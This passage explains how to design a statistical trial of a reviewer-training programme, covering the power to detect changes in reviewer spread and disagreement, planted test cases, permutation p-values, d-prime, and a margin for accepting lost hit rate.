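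The reviewer spread will be the hardest result to measure. Even if the programme halved the spread, a test with ten reviewers in each group would have only about an even chance of detecting the change, however many cases they judged. Disagreement is easier to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disagreement from 22% to 15%, the company would need about 480 double-reviewed cases in each group, or nearly 100 verdicts from each reviewer. Both reviewers of a case should come from the same group.

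To measure skill, the company could plant 50 problems and 50 harmless cases for each reviewer. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups' hit rates would then be at least 5 percentage points. Because reviewers vary, the company should calculate p-values by repeating the coin tosses on a computer. Ten pairs have 1,024 possible results, so the computer can try them all.

A lower hit rate may only mean that reviewers have become more lenient, as with reviewers A and C, so the company should compare d-prime too.

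Before starting, the company should also decide how many extra missed problems it would accept in return for greater consistency. It might reject any programme that could plausibly have lowered the hit rate by more than 5 points, even if the spread fell sharply. If the trial's margin of error were 5 points, a programme that left the measured hit rate unchanged would only just pass. A smaller trial would have a wider margin, so the same result couldn't rule out a drop of more than 5 points.
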